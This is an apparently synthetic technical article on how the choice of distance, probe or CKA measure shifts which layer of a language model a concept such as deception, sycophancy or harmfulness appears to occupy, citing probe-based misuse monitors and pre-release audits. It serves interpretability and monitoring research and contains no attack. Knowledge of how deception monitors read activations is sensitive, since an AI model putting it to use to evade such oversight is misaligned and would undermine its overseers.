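# How the choice of distance or separability measure changes where concepts appear to sit in a neural network

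## What it means to say that a concept sits somewhere in a network

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers who study its internals often assign a concept to one of them. A typical claim is that a model represents harmfulness, deception or truth "at layer 12". To choose the layer, researchers record the model's internal state at every layer for texts that involve the concept and texts that do not, compute a score for how strongly the two groups differ, and pick the layer with the highest score. Common scores measure the distance between the groups, how accurately a simple classifier tells them apart, or how much the model's output changes when researchers alter its internal state. Because these scores measure different quantities, they can be highest at different layers.

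### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. First, an attention module moves information between token positions, so the vector for a later word can reflect earlier words. Then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many of these studies use, has 32 layers, and Llama-3.3-70B has 80.

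Both modules add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum (leaving out some rescaling steps):

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the token's vector as it enters the network, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the vectors that layer k adds. The activation at layer ℓ is the value of h_ℓ at a given token position. Whatever layer 5 adds is still part of the sum at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it. A concept can therefore stay detectable many layers after the one that introduced it.

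Layer numbers are not always comparable across papers, because some authors count the input vector as layer 0 and others give that number to the output of the first layer. Models also differ in how many layers they have, so authors often give depth as a percentage. For example, layer 12 of 32 is at 37.5%.

### From a contrast set to a layer profile

Locating a concept in a network starts with a contrast set, two groups of texts that ideally differ only in the concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built one for deception from 306 true statements. They ran each statement through the model twice, once after an instruction describing an honest assistant and once after an instruction describing a deceptive one. They cut off the last five words of each statement, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and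 recorded activations only on the remaining words, which are identical in both versions. If they had included the instruction, a classifier could have succeeded by detecting the word "deceptive".

Suppose each recorded activation had only two numbers. Three harmless requests give (1, 0), (2, 8) and (3, 4), and three harmful ones give (4, 2), (5, 10) and (6, 6). The class averages are (2, 4) and (5, 6). The *mean difference* is the vector from the first average to the second, (3, 2), and its length, about 3.6, is the straight-line distance between them. The *within-class covariance* describes how much each number varies around its class average and whether the two numbers vary together. In both classes, the variance of the second number is sixteen times that of the first.

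A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labelled activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the toy case, it could ignore the second number and classify a request as harmful whenever the first exceeds 3.5, which sorts all six correctly. *AUROC* measures how well such scores separate the two classes without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The six examples form nine harmful–harmless pairs. The first number ranks all nine correctly, for an AUROC of 1, while the second ranks six correctly, for 0.67. Scoring along the mean difference (three times the first number plus twice the second) ranks seven correctly, for 0.78, because that score includes the noisy second number. If the next layer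 doubled every number, the distance between the averages would double and every AUROC would stay the same.

Repeating one such calculation at every layer gives a layer profile, and the layer with the highest value is the peak layer. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and declined slightly towards the end.

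Researchers normally choose a "best layer" by searching for this peak, usually with cross-validation. They fit the classifier on part of the examples, score it on the rest, rotate the parts, and average the scores. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B this way, for a probe that flags high-stakes conversations, such as medical advice. In the 32-layer Llama, Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and 20 for high stakes.

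Naming a single layer can suggest a much more precise location than the measurements support. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio measured an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. They chose layer 12 because their rule takes the earliest of the tied layers. It would be more accurate to say that deception was about equally readable across all ten layers.

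A profile may also have more than one peak. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, objects that the best-layer search picks out a single moment in a process that extends over many layers. Henry computed profiles for seven concepts in 35 models, measuring separation as the distance between class averages divided by the overall spread within the classes. The profiles had an average of 2.2 regions, each around its own peak. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the profile for temporal order has one peak at layer 4 and a higher one at layer 12, and a best-layer search would report only layer 12. Some of the extra peaks are slight, because Henry's method can count two peaks as separate when the dip between them is only 3% of the profile's maximum. But the case for publishing the whole profile does not depend on these slight peaks, and Barez and colleagues recommend analysing the trend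 across layers as well as the peak.

### Token position and direction

Even a well-supported layer number doesn't fully specify where a concept sits, because the residual stream holds a separate vector for each token, and neighbouring positions can carry different information. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction in chat models with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed template text. Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept landed among the harmless ones.

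Harmfulness and refusal also have different directions. The researchers took a harmfulness vector from the end of the instruction and a separate refusal vector, and found that adding either one to the activations of harmless requests could make the model refuse. When they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, the harmfulness vector changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal vector generally left it at "No". Someone who recorded activations only at the end of the prompt could therefore find a clear peak layer for "harmfulness" when they had actually located refusal. So a concept's full location includes a layer, a token position and a direction.

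### Distance, readability and use

The phrase "the concept is at layer L" can mean any of three things, each with its own measures: that the two classes are far apart there, that a classifier can detect the concept there, or that the model uses it there.

Claims about distance depend on geometry. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, while cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors. Mahalanobis distance measures distance relative to the data's spread in each direction. None of these necessarily tracks how well a classifier can read out a concept. Henry notes that two layers with the same separation score can differ in how well even the best possible classifier would do. The score divides by the total spread, which a few extreme dimensions dominate, whereas a classifier's performance depends on the spread along the line that separates the classes. Centered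 kernel alignment (CKA) instead scores from 0 to 1 how similar two whole sets of activations are, such as those of two layers, and on its own it doesn't involve any particular concept.

Probe accuracy and AUROC measure readability, meaning how well a classifier can recover a label from the activations on fresh examples. Barez and colleagues accept a high score as evidence that a property is present, and as a way to compare how strongly different layers encode it, but not as evidence that the model uses the property. The probe may rely on something that only correlates with the label, or later layers may never use the information. They also warn that a low score doesn't show the property is absent, since the probe may be too simple to detect it.

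A claim that a network uses a concept requires an intervention such as activation patching (swapping in an activation from another run), steering (adding a direction) or ablation (removing one). If the output changes as expected, something in the altered activation matters to the computation.

The layers where a probe can read a concept may not be the layers where the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens covering the objects, yet patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. The mismatch is milder in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, where a probe indicated the right region but could not single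 out the layer. According to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe restricted to a single direction was informative from layer 0 to layer 15 and perfect at layer 5, where intervening along that direction also had its largest effect.

The same gap exists between directions within a layer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truth probe down into smaller features of the activations and found that the features best aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's answers. The probe's weights alone could not show which features did.

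### What depends on the answer

Developers already choose layers for practical purposes, and different purposes require different evidence. One purpose is monitoring a deployed model for misuse. Probes suit this because the model computes its activations anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra compute. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one fixed layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. For monitoring, the concept must be readable at the chosen layer, whether or not the model uses what the probe reads. The probe must also work on unfamiliar text, which a profile computed on training data cannot guarantee. Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples of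 the kind they were trained on, but no more than 0.706 on role-play scenarios.

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour has to know where an intervention takes effect. Bajwa and Poesio ran a separate search for this. At each layer they added the mean difference to the activations and measured how far it moved the model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether a transcript showed the behaviour. They then picked the five neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect:

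| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best block for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |

For sycophancy and high stakes, detection peaked nine or ten layers after the block where steering had the strongest effect. These results come from one model, and the steering score is based on the model's verdict on a transcript. In most of the tests, steering had little effect on the text the model itself wrote.

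The number of layers steered also matters. *Stories in Space* (2026) first steered at layer 9 because its probes performed close to their best there, but the model's behaviour did not change. The shift was visible at layer 9 and faded within a few layers. When the paper steered a range of layers, the shift lasted through to the output. A failed intervention at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the concept there.

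Auditors face the same choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into English text, which Anthropic used in examining Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool reads a single middle-to-late layer. In one test, it indicated that the model, partway through a couplet, already planned to end it with "rabbit". When the researchers edited that plan to "mouse" and steered the model with the result, the steering worked only about half the time. One explanation they offer is that the plan matters most at a layer other than the one the tool reads. The plan may also be spread over several tokens, or the tool may have reconstructed it imperfectly. An auditor who inspects one layer could miss a concept for any of these reasons.

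Anyone choosing a layer for a monitor, an intervention or an audit needs to know how often distance and separability measures disagree about where a concept sits, and what evidence should decide between them.

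## What distance measures and linear classifiers compute

The common distance measures and linear classifiers all use the average activation of each class at a layer. They differ in whether and how they use the spread of activations around those averages, and this difference is enough to make them peak at different layers.

Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the two class averages, Δ = μ₁ − μ₀ the mean difference, and Σ the within-class covariance matrix, averaged over the two classes. The diagonal of Σ holds the variances, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of numbers. A dot between two vectors means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

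### The formulas

Euclidean distance is the length of the mean difference, where d is the number of entries in an activation:

‖Δ‖ = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δ_d²)

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the two averages as seen from the origin, the point where every entry is zero:

1 − (μ₀·μ₁) / (‖μ₀‖ ‖μ₁‖)

Cosine distance is 0 when the averages point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Neither formula contains Σ, so neither distance changes if the classes tighten or spread out around the same averages.

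Mahalanobis distance does contain it, through the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹:

D = √(Δ·Σ⁻¹Δ)

If the activation entries are uncorrelated, this formula divides each entry of Δ by that entry's standard deviation and then takes the Euclidean length of the result. If they are correlated, it does the same with Δ's components along the data's principal axes, which are perpendicular directions with no correlation between them. Whitening the activations with Σ and then measuring Euclidean distance gives the same distance.

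A simpler way to account for spread is to divide the Euclidean distance by a single number for the whole layer:

‖Δ‖ / √(tr Σ)

Henry's separation score is the trace, tr Σ, which is the sum of the variances. It needs no training or matrix inversion and is numerically stable.

The Fisher discriminant is a direction rather than a distance. A linear probe with weights w gives an activation h the score w·h. Fisher's criterion rates the weights by the squared gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the variance of the scores within a class:

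(w·Δ)² / (w·Σw)

The weights w = Σ⁻¹Δ maximise this ratio, and the maximum is D². Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance both describe a best case over all possible probes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) points out that Euclidean distance is the largest gap in average score that any weight vector of length 1 can produce. A weight vector in the direction of Δ produces this gap. Mahalanobis distance is the largest gap that any weight vector can produce when the gap is measured in standard deviations of the score.

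### From Mahalanobis distance to AUROC

Mahalanobis distance has an exact link to AUROC if both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) with the same covariance. The scores w·h then follow a bell curve in each class, with variance w·Σw and averages that lie w·Δ apart. Draw one random example from each class and subtract the scores. The result is also Gaussian, with average w·Δ and variance 2(w·Σw), because the variances of independent quantities add. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

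AUROC(w) = Φ( w·Δ / √(2 w·Σw) )

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. To find the best weights, use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives (w·Δ)² ≤ (w·Σw)(Δ·Σ⁻¹Δ), with equality only when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ. The ratio w·Δ / √(w·Σw) can therefore reach D but not exceed it, and so:

best linear AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to AUROCs of 0.76, 0.92, 0.98 and 0.998. A nonlinear classifier could not improve on these values. Sadeghi and Becker note that under the same assumptions the Fisher score rises with the likelihood ratio, the best possible basis for telling two distributions apart.

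AUROC levels off near 1, while D can keep growing. An AUROC of 0.996 corresponds to a distance of about 3.75, and any AUROC that rounds to 1.000 corresponds to at least 4.65. The ten layers at which Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes scored 0.996 or more could therefore differ substantially in Mahalanobis distance. To compare probes with AUROCs near 1, Sadeghi and Becker convert AUROC back into a distance, d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC).

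D assumes equal covariance and can understate how separable two classes are when their covariances differ. Suppose one class forms a tight cluster and the other a wide ring around it. The two classes have the same mean, so D is 0 and a linear probe does no better than guessing, but a classifier that used distance from the centre would separate them easily.

### Three layers with three different winners

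A small example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose each activation has two uncorrelated entries, x and y, and a researcher compares three layers:

| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | (100, 0) and (110, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (20, 0) and (20, 2) |
| Variance of x, variance of y | 100, 1 | 1, 1 | 100, 0.25 |
| Euclidean distance | 10 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Cosine distance | 0 | 1 | 0.005 |
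| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 1.41 | 4 |
| Best linear AUROC | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.998 |
| Distance over total spread | 0.995 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

Euclidean distance is highest at layer A, where the class averages are 10 apart in x. But x has a standard deviation of 10, so the classes overlap heavily, and layer A is the worst of the three for a probe. The cosine distance at layer A is 0 because both averages point in the same direction along the x axis. Cosine distance is highest at layer B, where the averages are at right angles, although the classes are only 1.41 standard deviations apart. At layer C the averages differ by only 2, but they differ along y, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. The classes are therefore four standard deviations apart, and a probe ranks almost every pair correctly.

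Dividing by total spread gives layers A and B almost equal scores and layer C a much lower one. This ranking differs from the Mahalanobis ranking, even though both measures take spread into account. Layer C scores low because nearly all its variance is in x, which is unrelated to the concept but still counts toward total spread. Deleting x from every activation at layer C would raise the score from 0.20 to 4 but leave the Mahalanobis distance at 4.

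The two measures rank layers in the same order when every layer has equal variance in all directions and no correlations, because the score is then D/√d. The score never exceeds D, since the total variance is at least as large as the variance along any one direction. A high score therefore guarantees that a linear probe can separate Gaussian classes, though a probe may also separate them when the score is low.

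### Which changes leave each measure the same

We can also compare the measures by which transformations of the activations leave the result unchanged. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies which transformations merely redescribe the same representation. Four transformations matter here. A shift adds the same vector to every activation. A rotation turns all activations about the origin. Uniform rescaling multiplies every entry by the same positive number. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions more than others, but it can't flatten any direction completely.

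| Measure | Shift | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | same | same | changes | changes |
| Cosine distance | changes | same | same | changes |
| Distance over total spread | same | same | same | changes |
| Mahalanobis distance | same | same | same | same |
| AUROC of the Fisher discriminant | same | same | same | same |

The last two rows follow from a short calculation. A linear map A turns Δ into AΔ and Σ into AΣAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The factors of A cancel in Δ·Σ⁻¹Δ.

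Cosine distance can change sharply when every point shifts by the same amount. Subtracting 105 from every x at layer A moves the class averages to (−5, 0) and (5, 0). They now point in opposite directions, so the cosine distance rises from 0 to 2, although the classes overlap exactly as before. Researchers often centre their data by subtracting the average of all examples. That average lies on the line between the two class averages, so after centring, the cosine distance between them is 2 at every layer. A cosine profile across layers is therefore informative only relative to some other reference point, which a paper reporting the profile should state.

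Invariance can be a disadvantage. If y at layer C is shrunk by a factor of 1,000, the Mahalanobis distance remains 4, even though the averages differ by only 0.002. A probe trained on the shrunken values works just as well, but a later layer whose weights stayed fixed might hardly respond to them. Mahalanobis distance measures how readable a difference is to a probe that can rescale the data freely, which the rest of the network cannot do.

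The mean difference and a probe's weights also respond differently to rescaling, which the table does not show. If y is multiplied by 10 in every activation, the y entry of Δ grows tenfold, while the y weight of an equivalent probe must shrink tenfold to keep its scores the same. Yao and colleagues therefore treat displacements (such as Δ) and probes as different mathematical objects, although software stores both as lists of d numbers. The cosine between a probe and a mean difference has meaning only relative to a chosen geometry for the space. For the same reason, a linear map can change the AUROC obtained by scoring examples along Δ, but not the AUROC of the Fisher discriminant.

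Yao and colleagues accept that a single trained model's lengths and angles are facts about that model, whatever transformations are possible in theory. But they add that a result based on them needs checking across training runs before anyone extends it beyond that model.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

Mahalanobis distance and the Fisher discriminant both require Σ⁻¹, but the covariance estimated from a typical contrast set has no inverse. Suppose the set has 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, and the model's activations have 4,096 entries. Within each class, the deviations from the class average add up to zero, so any one of them is determined by the other 299. The 600 deviations therefore span at most 598 dimensions. The estimated variance is zero along at least 3,498 independent directions, where the Mahalanobis formula would divide by zero.

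The same shortage of examples lets a linear probe fit any labels. A probe separates n points into two classes if its weights w and constant b make w·h + b equal 1 for every point in one class and −1 for every point in the other. These conditions form n equations with d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (in three dimensions, for instance, no three on a line and no four in a plane), the equations have a solution whatever the labels are. In a plane, a line can split three such points in every possible way, but no line can separate two opposite corners of a square from the other two. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can fit any labels on up to 4,097 points in general position. A researcher could label the 600 requests by tossing a coin and still find a probe that sorts them perfectly, so only performance on fresh examples is evidence that a layer encodes the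 concept.

### Between the Fisher direction and the mean difference

The usual remedy for a covariance without an inverse is to add a positive number λ to each of its diagonal entries. Statisticians call the result regularised discriminant analysis. With I for the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the probe's direction becomes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

Along each principal axis, this formula divides the corresponding component of Δ by the variance plus λ. When λ is small, low-variance axes receive much more weight than high-variance ones. When λ is much larger than the variances, the formula divides every component by nearly the same number, so the direction approaches that of Δ. Increasing λ from zero therefore moves the direction continuously from the Fisher discriminant toward the mean difference.

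In layers A, B and C the two ends of the family coincide, because Δ lies along a principal axis or the variance is the same in all directions. They come apart in the earlier toy example of six requests, where Δ is (3, 2), the variances are 1 and 16, and the covariance between the entries is 2. For two large Gaussian classes with those values, the family contains these directions:

| λ | Direction | Gap in standard deviations | AUROC |
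|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (11, −1) | 3.21 | 0.99 |
| 8.5 (the average variance) | (5.3, 1) | 2.22 | 0.94 |
| Very large (mean difference) | (3, 2) | 1.32 | 0.82 |

The Fisher discriminant gives y a negative weight, even though harmful requests have a higher y on average. Within each class, x and y tend to rise together, so an unusually high y suggests that x is also high by chance, and subtracting a little of y cancels some of that noise. The sign of a probe's weight on an entry therefore doesn't show whether the concept raises or lowers that entry.

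Sadeghi and Becker show that if Σ has no inverse, then as λ shrinks to zero the direction approaches the part of Δ that lies outside all the within-class variation in the training data, rather than the Fisher discriminant. Every training example of a class then gets the same score, so the separation on those examples is perfect by construction.

How much to regularise depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average variance per entry, which was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Setting λ = τ gives equal weight to the estimated covariance and to one with the same total variance spread equally in every direction. They tested 13 values of λ, from a thousandth of τ to a thousand times τ, on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Gemma and Qwen3.5-9B. AUROC on held-out examples was highest near τ, at 0.96 to 0.98,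 and dropped to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best with a larger λ than probing did. Scoring each layer with the mean difference alone can therefore badly underestimate how readable a concept is there.

Regularising with λI adds the same amount in every direction of the original coordinates, so an invertible linear map can now change the result. If λ is set to a multiple of τ, the result still doesn't change under uniform rescaling.

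Most published probes are logistic regressions, which fit their weights iteratively instead of computing them from Σ and Δ. Logistic regression arrives at the Fisher direction when it has unlimited data from Gaussian classes of equal covariance. When there are fewer examples than dimensions and almost no penalty on large weights, it tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the nearest examples of the two classes. Two papers that both report "linear probe accuracy" may therefore have used rather different directions.

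### Why real activations make the choice matter

Real activations share the features that distinguish layers A, B and C, including large differences in length. Yao and colleagues note that the norms (lengths) of residual-stream vectors grow through the network, and at about 44% depth Sadeghi and Becker found norms of roughly 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. A Euclidean layer profile could therefore rise towards the last layers even if the classes became no easier to tell apart, and comparing raw distances in Llama with those in Gemma would be pointless. Most current transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before passing them to each module. Doubling all activations at a layer would therefore double the Euclidean distances between them without changing the next module's input.

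Activations of unrelated texts also tend to share a common component. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. For vectors with 4,096 entries, their cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.016. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) measured the angles between activations for 128 random entities from the database Wikidata, in several language models and at multiple layers. The angles consistently deviated from 90°, which the paper attributes to a persistent bias in direction. A shared component affects the angle between class averages, so cosine distance may differ between two layers only because that component is larger in one of them.

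Finally, a few directions hold most of the variance, as x does at layer C. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to a handful of outlier dimensions, often linked to token frequency. These dimensions can lower Henry's score at a layer where the concept is easy to read, and they can also distort the mean difference. If the two groups of texts differ slightly in word frequency, they may account for much of Δ while adding little to a probe's accuracy.

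### A metric from the model's vocabulary

Mahalanobis distance takes its units from the contrast set, so its value depends on which texts a researcher happened to collect. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a geometry based on the model itself. A language model stores an output vector γ(y), called an unembedding, for every token y in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of the final activation h with each of these vectors and turns the results into probabilities:

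P(y) ∝ exp(h·γ(y))

Training adjusts the model only through these probabilities, and many geometries produce the same probabilities. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every h with (Aᵀ)⁻¹h leaves all the dot products unchanged but can change the angles and distances among the activations. Training alone is therefore no reason to expect ordinary Euclidean angles to reflect meaning.

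To single out a geometry, Park and colleagues add the principle that concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. They call such concepts causally separable. Male–female and English–French qualify because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). English–French and English–Russian do not, because a word cannot be in French and Russian at once. A causal inner product is a rule for computing dot products that makes every causally separable pair perpendicular.

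Finding one directly would require a list of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this with an assumption about the vocabulary: for a token drawn at random, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any concept separable from it. Learning that a random word is French, for example, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They also assume that a causal inner product exists and that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the whole space. These assumptions narrow the possibilities to a family with one free positive number per dimension. Park and colleagues know of no principle for setting those numbers. They set them all to 1, which gives:

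⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γ·Cov(γ)⁻¹γ′

Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. The formula resembles Mahalanobis distance, but with this covariance in place of the within-class covariance. LLaMA-2-7B has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, so there are enough tokens to estimate the covariance.

This version applies to unembeddings. For activations the matrix appears without the inverse, because activations and unembeddings transform in opposite ways. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, work this out, and for a mean difference the resulting length is:

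√(Δ·Cov(γ)Δ)

Adding Δ to the final activation changes the score of each token y by Δ·γ(y), and the formula gives the standard deviation of those changes across the vocabulary. Two classes are far apart by this measure if moving from one class's average activation to the other's would greatly change the tokens' scores relative to one another. Mahalanobis distance is large if the classes overlap little, so the two measures can disagree.

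Park and colleagues tested their causal inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, such as singular–plural and male–female, each defined by pairs of single-token words. Most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular. Surprisingly, most were also nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, although frequent–infrequent overlapped with many other concepts under the dot product and not under the causal inner product. In Gemma-2B, the dot product failed to capture the concepts' relationships, while the causal inner product still worked. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides some indirect support. It applied a sparse autoencoder, which breaks vectors into interpretable features, to the unembeddings and obtained meaningful features only after whitening them.

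Near-perpendicular concepts are weak evidence that the geometry is right. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated a follow-up analysis by Park's group with deliberately unsuitable inputs. After whitening, joy and sadness were perpendicular, although opposites should point in opposite directions. Categories filled with random words were also perpendicular, as were concepts in an untrained unembedding matrix. Whitening pushes the vocabulary's vectors towards right angles, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular.

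In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to 28 pairs of languages in three models. They conceded that whitening alone could explain most of the right angles between contrasts, so they examined the pairs of contrasts that were not perpendicular, which may be more informative. Those overlaps followed known relationships between the languages. Random noise would not produce that pattern, but a different metric might show it equally well.

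Acharya and colleagues tested whether the directions in Cov(γ) matter. They used the matrix to help transfer concept vectors between languages in 17 models, then repeated the procedure with matrices that had the same variances along random directions. The real matrix improved on a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, and the random ones did in 51.0%. This is weaker evidence against the causal inner product than it seems, because they whitened activations with the inverse of the covariance, as one would for unembeddings.

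In the same paper, Acharya and colleagues computed mean differences for 27 concepts from final-layer activations and split each one along the principal axes of Cov(γ), ordered from highest to lowest variance. On average, the axes needed to account for half of a concept vector held 93% of the vocabulary's variance, against 76% for random vectors. This suggests that the concepts lay mostly in low-variance directions, as at layer C. But the variance here is that of the vocabulary, and the activations could still vary widely in those directions.

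The causal inner product has two further limits for locating safety-relevant concepts. It requires concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, and Golechha and colleagues point out that sycophancy and truthfulness have no such pairs. Token pairs can also be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" may stand for playing cards instead of gender. Nguyen and Leng avoid token pairs by estimating concept directions from activations on contrasting prompts, but keep the vocabulary's covariance as one option for measuring the directions' lengths.

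The other limit is that Park and colleagues derive their geometry for the final activation, which the model multiplies directly by the unembeddings, and leave intermediate layers to future work. At layer 12 of 32, Δ affects the output partly directly, through the residual stream, and partly by changing what the 20 later layers add to that stream. Computing √(Δ·Cov(γ)Δ) at each layer would leave out the second effect, so it could miss a difference that affects the output only through later layers.

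## What centered kernel alignment can and cannot locate

Distance measures and linear probes compare two classes of text at a single layer. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares two sets of activations, recorded by running the same examples through two layers, two models, or one model under two conditions. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it to neural network research in 2019 to match corresponding layers in separately trained networks. Researchers have since used it to compare a model before and after a change, such as fine-tuning or a new system prompt, and to look for the layer where CKA is lowest. A low value shows that the activations at that layer changed, but not which concept changed.

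### How linear CKA works

Let X be the matrix of activations from the first source, with one row per example, and Y the matrix from the second. Both need the same n examples in the same order, but they can have different numbers of columns. Linear CKA, the usual version, takes three steps:

1. Subtract from each column its own average, so that every column averages zero.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry of K in row i and column j is the dot product of examples i and j, so K records which examples resemble each other in the first set. L does the same for the second.
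3. Treat K and L as two lists of n² numbers and take the cosine of the angle between them.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, give an equivalent formula that avoids the n-by-n matrices:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each pair of bars stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two patterns of similarity are identical up to a scale factor, and 0 if no column of X correlates with any column of Y.

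Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of activations leaves CKA unchanged, while stretching some directions more than others changes it. Ignoring rotations is useful for comparing separately trained models, whose axes need not correspond. But because CKA ignores shifts, it can miss changes that affect behavior. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation at a layer, CKA between the original and fine-tuned activations at that layer would be exactly 1. Steering also adds a vector to activations, and it can make a model refuse requests it would otherwise comply with.

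### Using a concept label as one of the two sets

CKA can measure a concept if one of the two sets is the concept's label. Suppose half of the n examples are harmful and half harmless, and Y is a single column with 1 for each harmful example and −1 for each harmless one. Its average is already zero, and YᵀY is n. XᵀY is the sum of the harmful activations minus the sum of the harmless ones, which is (n/2)Δ, where Δ is the mean difference. XᵀX is nS, where S is the total covariance, the spread of all activations around their common average. Substituting these gives:

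CKA = (n²/4)‖Δ‖² / (n · n‖S‖) = ‖Δ‖² / (4‖S‖)

The total covariance is S = Σ + ΔΔᵀ/4, where Σ is the covariance within the classes and Δ is the difference between their means. If neither class has any internal spread, ‖S‖ = ‖Δ‖²/4 and CKA reaches its maximum of 1.

For the three example layers from the previous section, the formula gives:

| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared mean difference | 100 | 2 | 4 |
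| Frobenius norm of total covariance | 125 | 1.80 | 100 |
| CKA with the label | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 1.41 | 4 |

CKA is highest at layer B and by far the lowest at layer C, which is the easiest of the three for a probe to read. Henry's score ranks the layers in the same order because it also counts layer C's large variance along x.

### High-variance directions dominate

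The same weakness affects comparisons between two sets of activations. Suppose both sets vary along the same principal axes, with variances λ₁, λ₂, … in the first and λ′₁, λ′₂, … in the second, and each example has the same relative position along every axis in both. CKA then reduces to:

CKA = Σ λᵢλ′ᵢ / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ λ′ᵢ²)

A direction with ten times the standard deviation of another has a hundred times the variance and contributes ten thousand times as much to the numerator of CKA. At layer C, the total variance is 100 along x and 1.25 along y, and only y carries the concept. Deleting y from every activation would erase the concept, but CKA between the original and edited activations would still be 0.9999.

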